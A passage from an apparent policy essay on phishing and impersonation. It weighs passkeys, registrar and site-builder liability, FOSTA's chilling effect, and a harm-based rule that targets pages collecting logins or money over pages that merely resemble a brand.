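Verification works much better when software does it for the user. A passkey, which replaces a password with a secret stored on the user's device, works only at the web address where the user created it. A customer who lands on brackenfordlogin.com has no password to type, and her device will not offer the passkey. Even a perfect replica of the real page cannot collect her login, and the parody can stay online. Passkeys do not stop a page that asks for a card number or a fake relative who asks for bail money, but they remove much of the reason to police resemblance.

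### Who should bear the risk

Brand owners and fraud agencies are right that complaints about single pages cannot keep up with the pages a phishing kit produces. Domain registrars and website builders can also see patterns that no single victim can, and they make a little money from scammers. Making them pay for some of the harm would give them a reason to look for those patterns.

The best evidence for this position would be a fall in victims' losses after a new duty began. A fall in one registrar's abuse figures may only mean that thieves have moved elsewhere. The GNSO draft proposes a review after two years and sensibly warns against relying on total abuse figures alone. It suggests data that registrars might keep, including the number of associated domains and the action taken on them, but omits the number of suspensions later reversed. Without that number, nobody could tell whether the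 duty was also leading registrars to take down lawful sites.

Free-speech advocates answer, as they do about the NO FAKES Act, that a company facing liability will refuse every imitation. They have a precedent in FOSTA, a law Congress passed in March 2018 that made websites liable for some sex-trafficking and prostitution content posted by users. Within days Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, closed its entire personals section, most of which was lawful, because it could not take the risk. FOSTA carried prison sentences and the FTC's proposal did not, so toolmakers might react less drastically.

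Researchers could test this by sending AI builders matched requests before and after a change in the law, some for a labelled parody of a bank and some for an innocent-sounding copy of its login page. If builders refused the parody more often but not the copy, the advocates would be right. If they refused the copy more often and still accepted the parody, the fear would look exaggerated. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* calls for clear ways to challenge suspensions, which would limit the harm in either case.

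Under a third view, the law would ignore resemblance and target the harmful act, usually taking money, logins or votes. Companies would have to stop a page that sends passwords to a stranger, or a cloned voice that gives voters the wrong date, however little it looked or sounded like anyone. They would not be responsible for hosting a perfect replica that took nothing. This approach fits ICANN's definition of phishing and the FTC's limit to commerce, and companies would check facts about a web form rather than judge whether something is parody.

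This approach has two gaps. Raphael Golb's false confessions did not take money or passwords, and the chief executive's calm warning about tap water could make people panic without asking them for anything. Courts would still have to deal with such cases afterward, under the laws on impersonation and likeness. The more serious gap is timing. Ji and Kim found that many phishing pages show no login form, so a company that waits for one will miss those fakes until a victim complains.

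The most important evidence for this approach is therefore how often builders and hosts could detect the harmful act before the first victim. They could find out by tracing a sample of confirmed frauds through their own records to see where each form sent its data and whether the customer had already connected it when the page went live. If most had, companies could block those pages at publication and leave other imitations alone. If thieves usually add the form later, or send visitors elsewhere to pay, companies would have to keep checking pages after publication, which is harder but still does not require them to decide what counts as a parody.
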